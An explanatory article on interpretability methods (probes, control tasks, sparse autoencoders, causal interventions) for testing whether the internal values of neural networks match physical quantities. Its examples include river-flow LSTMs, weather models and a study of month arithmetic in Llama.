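# Meaningful intermediate values in learned models and how they match the process being modelled

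## What does it mean for a value inside a model to be meaningful?

A learned model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes in numbers, such as the past year's rainfall and temperature, and outputs a number, such as today's flow in a river. The output for a given input depends on the model's parameters, which are numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs agree reasonably well with the recorded cases. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) point out in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* that Newton's law of gravity is also a fixed function with a parameter that has to be measured. They see the difference as mostly one of size, since Newton's law has one parameter and a large neural network can have billions.

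A neural network is made of layers, the first of which holds the input. Each later layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero). The output layer gives the prediction, and the layers in between are called hidden layers. A network that processes a sequence, such as a daily weather record, also carries a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from one step to the next. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a well-known example.

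An intermediate value is any number or list of numbers that a model computes between its input and its output. Calling these values "hidden" is slightly misleading, because anyone with the model's files can print all of them. It is harder to know what they represent. Beisbart and Räz (2022) observe in *Philosophy of science at sea* that even scientists who have every parameter cannot easily connect the activity of the units with features they recognise in the data. When does an intermediate value stand for something in the process being modelled, such as the snow lying in a catchment or a disc on a game board?

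Most testing doesn't examine whether the values inside a model are meaningful. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish behavioural study from mechanistic study. Behavioural study collects inputs and outputs on a finite test set and treats the model as a closed box, while mechanistic study examines the intermediate values and the parameters that produce them. They note that two models with identical behaviour may carry out radically different computations.

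### Two programs with one output

Two programs can give the same output on every input while computing different intermediate values. Suppose program A takes three numbers x, y and z, computes s = x + y, and then returns s·z. Program B takes the same numbers, computes p = xz and q = yz, and then returns p + q. On (3, 4, 5), A computes 7 and then 35, while B computes 15 and 20 and then 35. B never computes 7, but 7 can easily be recovered from B's values as (15 + 20)/5.

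Neural networks can also produce the same output from different internal values. A network with one hidden layer and no non-linear functions multiplies its input by one matrix and the result by another. Only the product of the two matrices affects the output, so anyone can stretch or rotate the hidden values and undo the change in the second matrix. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) analysed networks of this kind and ran simulations of non-linear ones. They found that networks can share outputs while having different internal representations, and can also have similar representations while computing different things. This freedom is limited when networks have to withstand noise in their parameters, because they must then use representations specific to the task.

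Whether 7 is "in" program B depends on how much we mean by "in". We can distinguish three grades of meaning: someone can read the value out, the model uses it, or it stands in the same relations to other values as its counterpart in the process.

Reading out is the weakest. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a permissive sense of "representation" in which an internal state represents anything it carries information about. In that sense a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and B's values represent 7. So do the inputs, 3 and 4, before either program runs. How much a successful reading shows therefore depends on how much computation the reader does. The signals leaving the retina contain the information needed to identify an object, but extracting the identity takes a lot more processing. Baker and colleagues would say that the information is in an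 unusable format. With program B, a reader that can divide recovers 7 from p, q and z, but one restricted to fixed weighted sums of p and q fails when z varies.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) addresses this by fixing a class of simple readers in advance. A value counts as learned only if no equally simple reader could have taken it straight from the input. If a reader may only pick out one number, A's s counts, because s equals x + y and no single input does, while B has no value that counts. If the reader may also add numbers, it can get the sum from the inputs, so even A's s no longer counts. The result for a transparent two-line program therefore depends on the choice of reader, and this dependence also matters when the reader is itself a small trained model, or probe.

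Saying that a program uses a value is a stronger claim. If we overwrite the 7 with 10 while program A is running, which is called an intervention, the output changes from 35 to 50, as it should for a sum of 10. Program B has no such number to overwrite. We could make its output 50 by changing p and q, but both 25 and 25 and 30 and 20 would work, and nothing in the program determines which pair to use.

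A value can also be easy to see in a model and have no effect on its output. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss two small logic circuits for a puzzle that psychologists have used with infants and chimpanzees. The puzzle is to decide, given two pairs of objects, whether the relation within one pair (same or different) also holds within the other. One circuit checks the left pair, checks the right pair and compares the two results. The other checks the left pair, works out the final answer directly from all four objects, and passes that answer on. The two circuits always give the same output. In the second circuit, however, no later step uses the result for the left pair, and the circuit never computes the result for the right pair, even though comparing its two intermediate values would recover it.

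Geiger and colleagues also adopt a requirement from the philosophy of mind, that a value which represents something must be able to misrepresent it. The value s in program A meets this requirement. If we overwrite its 7 with 10, the program gives exactly the wrong answer we would expect if it took the sum to be 10.

Much of the evidence about language models shows that a model uses an intermediate value, but not that the value's relations to other values match those in the process being modelled. For example, Li and colleagues cite a network trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the mood of the review, and holding that neuron at zero or at one produced negative or positive text. This is rather striking evidence that the network uses the neuron, but nobody has an equation for a reviewer's mood, so there is little to compare the neuron's relations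 with.

The strongest grade needs a process to compare with. Suppose two pipes deliver 3 and 4 litres of water a minute into a single channel, which runs into a tank for 5 minutes. The tank ends up with 35 litres. A gauge in the channel would show 7 litres a minute, and program A's s has the position that the channel's flow has: it depends on both pipes and not on the duration, and together with the duration it settles the total. Program B's 15 and 20 have no position in this plumbing. (It is true that 15 of the litres came through one pipe, but that is bookkeeping about the water. No part of the apparatus holds 15 litres.)

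Suppose instead that each pipe fills its own tank for 5 minutes and both tanks then empty into a larger one. The total is still 35 litres, but now 15 and 20 are the contents of real tanks and no gauge anywhere would show 7, so program B is the one whose intermediate values match the process. Neither program has changed, so whether a program's intermediate values are meaningful in this sense depends on both the program and the process.

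Philosophers call this relation structural correspondence. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) defines it as a way of assigning internal states to outside things so that a pattern of relations among the states preserves a pattern of relations among the things. Baker and colleagues say the same idea is called "iconic" in philosophy and "equivariance" in machine learning. They don't rank their senses of representation, since each suits a different kind of research, but the differences in strength matter a great deal for the narrower question of whether a model has captured how a process works.

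### What there is to match

Deciding between A and B took some knowledge of the plumbing. Such knowledge, the known structure of a process, comes in several kinds, and the version with the channel has an example of each:

- **Variables.** The flow in the channel is a quantity with a value at every moment, whether or not anyone measures it.
- **Dependencies.** The pipes affect the tank only by way of the channel. Block the channel and it no longer matters what the pipes deliver.
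- **Equations.** The volume in the tank equals the flow in the channel times the duration.
- **Conservation laws.** Water neither appears nor vanishes at the junction, so the channel carries exactly what the pipes bring.

Some of these descriptions allow more precise tests than others. With only a list of variables, we can look for a number inside the model that changes with each one. If we also know the dependencies, we can predict which values should change after an intervention and which should stay the same. An equation also tells us how much they should change, so doubling s must double the output if z stays the same. Conservation laws are different because a model's output can obey one even if none of its intermediate values corresponds to anything in the process. For example, Program B accounts for every litre of water in the channel without having a value that represents the channel.

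Scientists also understand some processes far better than others. The rules of a board game are complete and exact. Newton's law is simple enough that, as Gambhir and colleagues remark, a physicist can expect closed orbits from its form alone, whatever the strength of gravity. They contrast this with the density of dark matter halos, the clumps of unseen mass around galaxies. Cosmologists have formulas for the density and understand how each parameter affects the curve, but they fitted the parameters to simulations and cannot explain why the curve has that shape. If a network's internal values matched such a formula, this would show that they match a good description of the halos, but not that they match the mechanism behind it.

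### Where this sits among definitions of interpretability

This question belongs to the field of interpretability, whose researchers have never quite agreed on what the word means. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) distinguishes several meanings. A model is simulatable if a person could step through the entire calculation in reasonable time. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it reaches a unique solution. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might correspond to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150".

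Decomposability comes closest to the subject here, but it doesn't require a model to match the process being modelled. Programs A and B are both fully decomposable, yet only one of them matches a given arrangement of pipes. Intuitive explanations can also be fragile. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether the model also receives indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. More recently, *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes that a model should have individually describable parts whose composition equals the whole. It also requires the description to approximate the model's internal computation as well as its outputs, which would at least rule out using a description of A to explain B.

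In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) define the field by its purpose, as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships contained in data. They judge an interpretation by the model's predictive accuracy, by descriptive accuracy (how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned) and by relevancy (whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into its problem). They also separate model-based methods, which constrain a model's form in advance and may reduce its predictive accuracy, from post hoc methods, which analyse a model after training.

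The statement "it adds the flows and multiplies by the minutes" has perfect descriptive accuracy for program A and is false of program B, although their predictive accuracy is identical. The framework therefore distinguishes the two programs, as it should. But when program B is described correctly and applied to the channel, both accuracies are perfect even though its intermediate values match nothing in the plumbing. Gambhir and colleagues use "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting that structure with knowledge of the scientific domain, which they think can only come afterwards. Matching intermediate values to a process is explainability in their sense.

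Philosophers disagree about what is supposed to be understood. Beisbart and Räz note that some definitions concern how the system operates, while others, like that of Murdoch and colleagues, concern relationships in the data, and that these appear to be different things. The model and the data both relate to what philosophers call the target system, such as a tumour or a river. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a mechanism found inside a network is at first only a hypothesis about the domain and must be tested against evidence from outside the model, because the network may compute the data differently from how the world produced them.

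### Whether right outputs are enough

A sceptic may say that it doesn't matter whether intermediate values are meaningful as long as the answers are right. Lipton notes that if trust is simply confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model deserves trust and interpretation serves no purpose. That position is sensible in some work. When physicists already have a reliable but slow simulation, Gambhir and colleagues accept that a network that reproduces it faster can remain largely a black box, provided somebody establishes where it stops being valid. The philosopher Emily Sullivan, whose argument Beisbart and Räz review, claims that opaque models can also improve understanding. A scientist can use a program for factorials without knowing how it calculates them, and in the same way an opaque network for recognising melanoma can improve people's understanding of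 melanoma. On Sullivan's account, that understanding is limited by "link uncertainty", which is poor evidence about how the model relates to its target.

The usual reply is that right answers can come from wrong reasons. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that appeared to solve arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof, apparently to the satisfaction of a commission of experts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to the questioner's posture and failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. A century later, an image classifier recognised horses almost perfectly by a copyright tag that many of the horse pictures carried. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a network that detected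 pneumonia on chest X-rays from markers specific to each hospital. Ordinary testing misses such faults because the test data often contain the same misleading cues as the training data, so accuracy stays high until the conditions change.

These stories show a little less than people sometimes conclude from them. Pfungst only had to change the conditions and watch the outputs, not look inside the horse, so a defender of output testing can fairly claim Hans as a success. But the method depends on the tester thinking of the right condition to change.

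Murdoch and colleagues describe a medical case that shows the benefit of inspecting the inside of a model. Researchers fitted a model to 14,199 pneumonia patients, with 46 facts about each, to predict who would die. The model was a sum of separate terms for single facts and pairs of facts, so a person could inspect each term by itself. One term gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. Asthma actually raises that risk, but the hospital data showed the reverse because all the patients with asthma had received aggressive care, which had worked. The term was right about patients treated this way, and data from more of them would only have confirmed it, but using it to decide who could safely wait for a bed would have killed people. The researchers found the fault by looking through the terms, a method that doesn't require suspecting asthma beforehand.

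The reply doesn't apply to programs A and B, because they agree on all inputs and so no new data could favour one of them. The sceptic is right for someone who only wants totals from this plumbing as it stands, but the difference matters when the process changes. Suppose the channel can carry at most 10 litres a minute and the rest spills over the side. Pipes delivering 8 and 6 litres a minute would then leave 50 litres in the tank after 5 minutes, but both programs give 70. Program A can be corrected by capping s, the value that stands for the channel, at 10. No cap on p or q alone will correct program B, so whoever fixes it has to use the total to work out the channel's flow.

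## How is a known quantity looked for inside a trained model?

Program A has a variable for the channel's flow because a person put it there. Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers inside a trained network, so researchers have to search for any that stand for a physical quantity. River models are a good place to start, because the quantities to look for are fairly obvious. Some rain soaks into the soil and some precipitation lies as snow until spring, so not all of the water reaches the river right away. Hydrologists have long written process models, which have variables for these stores of water and equations for how they fill and drain. A network that predicts a river's flow from the weather also has to carry information forward from past weather, and that information may or may not resemble a store of water.

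The LSTM is a promising candidate because its memory cells work rather like leaky buckets. De la Fuente, Ehsani and colleagues (2024), in *Toward interpretable LSTM-based modeling of hydrological systems*, set the two side by side. In the simplest reservoir model, today's storage is yesterday's storage plus what flowed in minus what flowed out. An LSTM's memory cell c changes by a similar rule:

c(t) = f · c(t − 1) + i · g

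Here g is new material the network computes from today's inputs and its own previous output, f is the fraction of the old value the cell keeps, and i is the fraction of the new material it adds. The network recalculates f and i every day. But the cell resembles a store only in form, because c need not be an amount of water. It can be negative or mix rainfall with temperature and sunshine. There are also far more cells than stores. De la Fuente and colleagues count 20 to 365 cells, or more, in many published river LSTMs, compared with two to six stores in most simple process models.

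Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, compared cells with stores one at a time. They trained a separate ten-cell LSTM for each of two American catchments, one snowy and one without snow. They had no measurements of the stores, so they took the values from an established process model. Several cells correlated with the soil stores, and in the snowy catchment some correlated with the snow. As expected for snow, precipitation raised the value of the cell that followed the snow best and sunshine lowered it, and both had an effect only when temperatures were around or below freezing. Khandelwal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Physics Guided Machine Learning Methods for Hydrology*, trained an LSTM on river flow that a process model had simulated, so they had exact values for the stores. They found that some of its 28 hidden features resembled soil water and snowpack,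 but they judged the agreement "not very high". The snow feature, for instance, declined much more gradually than the snowpack.

Comparing cells one at a time has two drawbacks. The best of 28 features will look a bit like snow by chance, particularly since so much in a catchment follows the seasons. The network also need not keep a quantity in a single cell. It might hold soil moisture as the difference between two cells, in which case neither cell need look much like soil moisture, just as neither 15 nor 20 in program B looks like 7.

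### Fitting a probe

A probe combines all the cells at once, and using one takes four steps:

1. Freeze the trained network, run it over many inputs and record its internal values at every step.
2. Pair each recorded list of values with an independent figure for the quantity at the same place and time.
3. Fit a simple model that predicts the quantity from the internal values.
4. Score its predictions on places or dates that played no part in the fitting.

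Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, brought this method to hydrology from research on language models. Their probe for soil moisture is a weighted sum:

ŝ = b + β₁c₁ + β₂c₂ + … + β₆₄c₆₄

The values c₁ to c₆₄ are that day's contents of the LSTM's 64 memory cells, the β's are weights, b is a constant and ŝ is the probe's estimate of the true figure s. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights and the constant that make this expression as small as possible:

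(1/2n) Σ (s − ŝ)² + α [ρ Σ |βⱼ| + ½(1 − ρ) Σ βⱼ²]

The first part adds up the squared errors over all n pairs. The part in brackets penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the data. Its first term pushes the weights of uninformative cells to exactly zero, and its second spreads the weight among cells that rise and fall together. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty, and ρ sets the mix of the two terms. Lees and colleagues used α = 1.0 and ρ = 0.15.

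### Soil moisture and snow in 669 catchments

The LSTM in this study covered 669 catchments in Great Britain. Its inputs were a year of daily precipitation, temperature and potential evapotranspiration (how much water the air could take up if the ground supplied it), along with 21 fixed facts about each catchment. It was trained only to predict river flow and never received soil moisture or snow data. Lees and colleagues then fitted one probe per soil layer for the whole country, so the same 64 weights had to work both on the wet west coast of Scotland and in dry eastern England.

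They also ran two controls. In one, the probe had to predict a catchment's soil moisture from the memory cells of a different catchment. In the other, they shifted the cells by 180 days relative to the soil moisture. The correlations were as follows (the control runs started from slightly different baselines than the main result, which is a median over catchments):

| Soil depth | Main result | Baseline for controls | Shuffled in space | Shifted in time |
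|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Both controls lower the scores, so the memory cells do contain information specific to the place and the date. But a correlation of 0.76 from the wrong catchment is high. British catchments share much of their weather, and a probe can score fairly well from that alone. The seasons probably also raise the scores after the time shift. Lees and colleagues refitted the probe to the shifted data, and since a half-year shift swaps winter and summer, a probe can recover a regular yearly cycle by reversing the signs of its weights.

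The paper labels the main soil scores as training-period results, so it skips the fourth step. Overfitting is probably a minor concern, because there are only 65 numbers to fit and daily records from 669 catchments.

Snow matters in only 33 of the 669 catchments, those where more than 5% of precipitation falls as snow. When Lees and colleagues fitted a snow probe to all 669, every weight came out as zero, so the probe detected nothing. When they fitted it to just the 33 snowy catchments, using the same LSTM, the median correlation was 0.84. Snow was so rare in the full set that tracking it reduced the average error by less than the penalty on the weights. A probe's failure to find a quantity is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

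The paper overstates what these correlations show. It treats the 0.84 correlation for snow as meaning that the probe describes 84% of the variance, but the share of variance is the square of the correlation, which is about 71%. The abstract also reports R² above 0.8, but of the four median soil correlations in the main result, only the 0.90 exceeds 0.8 when squared. The 0.77 for the deepest layer gives 59%.

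Even the squared correlations overstate the probe's accuracy, because a correlation ignores the level around which a series moves. In a catchment with unusually dry soil, the probe's output rose and fell at the right times but stayed centred on the national average, as might be expected with a single constant b for the whole country. Adding the catchment's identity as an input, which in effect gives each catchment its own constant, largely solved the problem. So did replacing the linear probe with a small neural network, without any catchment label. Lees and colleagues conclude that the memory cells contain the average levels, but in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

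The probe's target soil moisture values came from ERA5-Land, a global dataset that a land-surface model computes from past weather records without directly using soil moisture observations. The study therefore shows that an LSTM's memory agrees with another model's estimates of soil moisture. Lees and colleagues acknowledge this and repeated the test with a satellite product, for which the median correlation fell to 0.64. The satellite product and ERA5-Land have a median correlation of only 0.50 with each other, so the lower score may reflect uncertainty in the soil moisture data as much as anything about the LSTM.

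### When the probe does the work

A flexible enough probe can compute a quantity that the network never computed. Given enough examples and the inputs in any recoverable form, it could learn the whole task by itself, and its high score would then reflect what the probe learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe is learning the task by itself.

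Hewitt and Liang worked with ELMo, a language model that produces a list of numbers for each word in a sentence, and with probes that read each word's part of speech from those numbers. There are 45 possible tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb and "quickly" as a plural noun. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to represent these assignments, so a probe can only get them right by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its score on the real tags minus its score on the random ones.

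A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0. A neural probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are practically tied on the real tags, but the neural probe could learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered its score on the real tags.

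The neural probe that recovered each catchment's average soil moisture would benefit from a similar check. The LSTM receives 21 fixed facts about every catchment, so its memory cells may well identify the catchment, and a flexible probe could then memorise an average for each catchment much as it memorises tags for words. The control would be to give every catchment a made-up average. If the probe recovered these about as well as the real averages, its success with the real ones would be poor evidence that the LSTM represents how wet each catchment is.

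One weakness of control tasks is that the control score doesn't depend only on the probe, because some internal values make it easier to memorise words than others do. When Hewitt and Liang compared two layers of ELMo, the first layer gave slightly better scores for part of speech (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because a probe can identify the word itself more easily from that layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a sharper conflict, in which control tasks ranked one kind of probe as the least selective while the paper's other tests ranked it as the most selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead scoring probes by the number of bits needed to describe the labels given the internal values, a measure that penalises complicated probes.

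Another option is to fit both a simple and a flexible probe, and to trust the simple one if the flexible one is not significantly more accurate. In *Tracing the Unlabeled Storm* (2026), a study of an atmospheric model, linear probes reached R² values between 0.67 and 0.85 on five weather variables, and a tuned neural probe did not significantly improve on any of them.

The same worry applies to less obvious kinds of reader. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, studied the weather models GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather. Each has an encoder that turns the current weather into internal values, a series of 16 to 48 blocks that revise those values, and a decoder that turns the result into a forecast. Beylich and colleagues passed the values after each block to the model's own decoder to see what the forecast looked like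 at that stage. Values at different depths use different coordinates, so the researchers first trained a "translator" for each depth, consisting of a matrix and a constant, to map the values there to the final ones. The output is an ordinary weather map, and the method doesn't require choosing a target quantity in advance.

In all three models, the forecast improved with nearly every block, and large-scale patterns settled before small ones. Even with all the blocks skipped, the forecast was fair. In GraphCast, its error for most variables was 30–70% of the error from assuming that the weather won't change. For the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface (a standard map of the large-scale flow), the correlation between the predicted change and the full model's was 0.82 in GraphCast and 0.61 in the other two models. Beylich and colleagues attribute this to the encoder and decoder. The translator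 may also contribute, since training it to map the first values to the final ones makes it a small forecaster. It applies the same matrix everywhere on the globe, so it cannot move information from place to place, but it could extrapolate a local trend from the two input times that each model receives.

### When the inputs already hold the answer

Even a simple, selective probe can succeed by reading something that only correlates with the quantity of interest. Soil moisture depends largely on recent rainfall and evaporation, so a network that kept only a fading record of the rain would contain a good stand-in for it, even without anything like a soil store. The controls of Lees and colleagues don't rule this out, because a catchment's rain record is just as specific to its place and date as its soil moisture is. Ruling it out requires showing that an equally simple probe can't read soil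 moisture directly from the inputs, a test similar to the condition set by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg.

Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Land-Surface Hydrology World Model from Satellite Observations*, trained a model of soil water in the southern Great Plains of the United States to predict satellite signals from rainfall and other weather, without ever giving it a soil moisture value. They then compared its internal state with readings from sensors buried 5 cm deep at 28 stations. These readings are real measurements, whereas ERA5-Land values are calculated. In a version that used neural networks to turn the state into satellite signals, a linear probe fitted on earlier years reached a median correlation of 0.81 with the sensors in a later year. A regression on the rain history alone reached 0.79.

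On that evidence, a probe could have got nearly all of its success from the rain record. To separate the two explanations, the researchers looked at 36 storms of at least 10 mm that a station's gauge had recorded but the satellite rain estimate had missed. The sensors showed a median rise in soil moisture of 0.052 (as a fraction of soil volume). The regression's estimate, based only on the faulty rain record, stayed flat. The soil store in the main version of the model, which the researchers could read without a probe, rose by 0.009 and was closer to the sensor readings than the regression's estimate in 26 to 28 of the 36 storms, depending on the training run. The model's state therefore contains information from the satellite signals it also receives that is missing from the rain record, although it reflected only about a sixth of the actual wetting.

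Another useful baseline is an untrained network of the same design. Even with random parameters, a network preserves some information about its input, so a probe can often read a good deal from it. In *Readable Is Not Steerable*, Modgil (2026) used this baseline in a study of simulated two-dimensional fluid flow, and fixed the criteria for success before opening the test data. The main network learned to predict its own later internal values from earlier ones as the flow evolved. Modgil then used linear probes to look for several quantities in the network, including enstrophy, which measures the total amount of swirling in the fluid.

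For enstrophy the probe reached an R² of 0.930, compared with 0.727 for the untrained network, so training helped. But Modgil also trained the same kind of network on made-up dynamics that no fluid obeys, and there the probe reached 0.956. A network given only single snapshots, which contain no motion, did better still. For viscosity, which controls how quickly the swirls die away, the trained network scored 0.457 and the untrained one 0.481. Modgil concluded that the results did not support the hypothesis that learning to predict the flow had organised the network around fluid quantities. The comparison with made-up dynamics isn't perfectly fair, because those flows changed more slowly and were easier to predict. Even so, without these baselines the 0.930 could have been mistaken for evidence that the network had learned some fluid mechanics.

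### Searching without a target

As Lees and colleagues acknowledge, a probe can only find what somebody already knows to look for. In a newer approach, researchers first break the internal values into components and then try to identify those components. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rebuilds each list of internal values from a few of them.

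MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, looked for tropical cyclones inside GraphCast. At each of 40,962 points on the globe, the model's eighth layer holds 512 numbers, which they re-expressed using a dictionary of 4,096 features with at most 32 active at a time. They then compared individual features with maps on which people had marked tropical cyclones. The best feature had an F1 score of 0.48, where 1 would mean that it picked out every cyclone location with no false alarms. The best single number from the original 512 scored only 0.01, so it barely identifies cyclones, but a probe that combined all 512 would be a stronger comparison.

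They also found features that followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year, although GraphCast has no sea ice among its inputs or outputs. They suggest that the model infers the ice from other variables, but stress that they have only a correlation. Caution is sensible because sea ice has a strong yearly cycle, as does nearly everything else near the poles. When they repeated the procedure on an untrained GraphCast, its features also had daily and yearly rhythms, which must have come from the weather data. But these features mostly marked out fixed regions of the globe and looked much less like weather.

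A dictionary with thousands of entries also brings back the problem of picking the best match, on a much larger scale. In *Sparse probes and murky physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) extracted 22,528 features from the middle of Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that predicts many kinds of fluid motion. In a simulation of fluid layers sliding past each other, the best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy over time. To estimate how high a correlation could arise by chance, they shuffled the enstrophy values 100 times and obtained a significance threshold of 0.30. About 10% of all the features, or more than 2,000, exceeded this threshold.

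A shuffled baseline is probably too easy to beat here, because any two quantities that drift steadily as a flow develops will correlate, and shuffling the time steps destroys the drift. Modgil therefore removed the trend over time before scoring most of the probes, so that tracking how late it was in the simulation would not raise a network's score. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald instead looked at where in the fluid their top features were active. Some followed the channels between layers for a while, but their behaviour could change completely from one time step to the next, and a feature with a clear pattern in one simulation could lose it in another with a different viscosity.

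## How can one tell whether the model uses the value?

Probes and sparse autoencoders only observe a network, so they cannot show whether later layers use a value. A probe would find the result for the left pair in both of the logic circuits that Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss, although only one of the circuits uses it. To learn whether a network uses a value, researchers have to change the value while the network runs and see whether the output changes as it should. They have done this, for example, with the values that represent the discs on an Othello board in a network that predicts the next move.

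For a program or network M, we can write M[V ← v](b) for its output on input b after an intervention that sets the intermediate value V to v. The result can mislead if V never takes the value v in normal use, because nothing in training determines how later layers respond to it. Researchers therefore usually take v from a second run of the same model. In an interchange intervention, the model runs on a base input b, but with V replaced by V(c), the value it had on a source input c:

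M[V ← V(c)](b)

To test whether the model uses some simple algorithm, we make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

### The test on programs A and B

Suppose the hypothesis is that a program adds x and y and then multiplies the sum by z. Let the base input be (3, 4, 5) and the source input be (1, 1, 2). The source's sum is 2, so swapping it into the base run should give an output of 2 · 5 = 10.

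| Program | Value swapped | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | s | 2 · 5 | 10 |
| B | p | 2 + 20 | 22 |
| B | q | 15 + 2 | 17 |
| B | p and q | 2 + 2 | 4 |

A necessarily passes because it is the hypothesis written as a program. B fails whichever values we swap, although the two programs give the same output on every input when we swap nothing.

The result depends on the source. If the source were (1, 1, 5) instead, B's p and q would both be 5, and swapping both would give the predicted 10. This swap fails only when the base and the source have different values of z, so B would wrongly pass a test without such pairs.

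### Values spread over several neurons

Real networks seldom keep a quantity in a single neuron. Suppose a version of program A stores s − z and s + z, and works out s and z from them before multiplying. The stored numbers are 2 and 12 on the base input and 0 and 4 on the source. Swapping the first number gives 36, swapping the second gives 3, and swapping both gives 4. The program uses the sum, but the test doesn't detect this because neither number holds the sum by itself.

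The remedy is an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites the program's internal state h in new coordinates. Here a rotation by 45 degrees would do (apart from a change of scale), since it puts s on one axis and z on the other. We rewrite the base state and the source state, swap only the coordinates that we have assigned to V, and convert the result back:

h* = φ⁻¹(V-coordinates of φ(h_c), other coordinates of φ(h_b))

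The program then continues from h*. An algorithm H is a causal abstraction of a network N if there is an alignment map for which the two respond alike, whatever the base b and the source c:

N[h ← h*](b) = H[V ← V(c)](b)

If H has several variables, this must hold for swaps of each one and of several at once. Researchers can test only a finite number of pairs, so they report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tested pairs on which the two outputs agree.

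Nobody knows in advance which rotation will work for a given network. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds one by training. It looks for a matrix R whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length one, and uses them to make the swap:

h* = h_b + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_b)

Rᵀh gives the coordinates of a state h within the k-dimensional subspace spanned by the columns of R. The formula replaces the base state's component in that subspace with the source state's and leaves everything perpendicular to the subspace unchanged. Training keeps the network's own parameters fixed and adjusts R until the network's outputs after the swap match the algorithm's. This match is the only training criterion for R, whereas a probe is trained to predict the value of V.

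### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) used DAS to study how Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, works out which month is six months after August. Two algorithms would give the right answer, and like A and B they differ only in their intermediate values. One moves six places round a circle of twelve months. The other numbers August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The circle was a reasonable guess because earlier work had found that language models represent months and weekdays in circles.

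Llama keeps a long list of numbers for each word of the question, which its layers update in turn. Each layer first brings in information from other words, then applies a small feed-forward network, or MLP, to each word's list separately. Feucht and colleagues trained separate rotations for the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. Replacing the starting month in "two months after April" with the one from "six months after October", for instance, should make the model answer December. They did the same for weekdays, hours of the day and ordinary sums of two numbers up to 100.

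The results for the four tasks were very similar. In the three calendar and clock tasks, swapping the starting point or the amount to add at the last word of the question, just before the MLP in layer 18, produced the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. Just after that MLP, accuracy for swaps of the starting month fell by about 80 points, while swaps of the answer now worked almost perfectly. The model therefore seems to combine the two quantities in layer 18.

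To find out which algorithm Llama uses there, the researchers swapped states between tasks. If Llama answers month questions by first computing a sum such as 14, then inserting the state from "6 + 8" into a month question should make it answer February. At layer 18, the swap produced the predicted month about as often as Llama answers such questions correctly without the swap, and it succeeded at least 40% of the time on all three cyclic tasks. The researchers also inserted states from month questions into sums. Llama then gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high (such as 114 for 14), and it never gave a month.

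These swaps can distinguish the two algorithms. A model that counts round a circle of twelve does not need to distinguish a total of 3 from a total of 15, since both mean March, but in Llama the two totals produced different numbers. Llama also gets some month questions wrong, such as "twenty months after October", where the correct total is 30. For the questions it answered wrongly, the swap still produced the correct total in 63% of cases, so Llama had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month.

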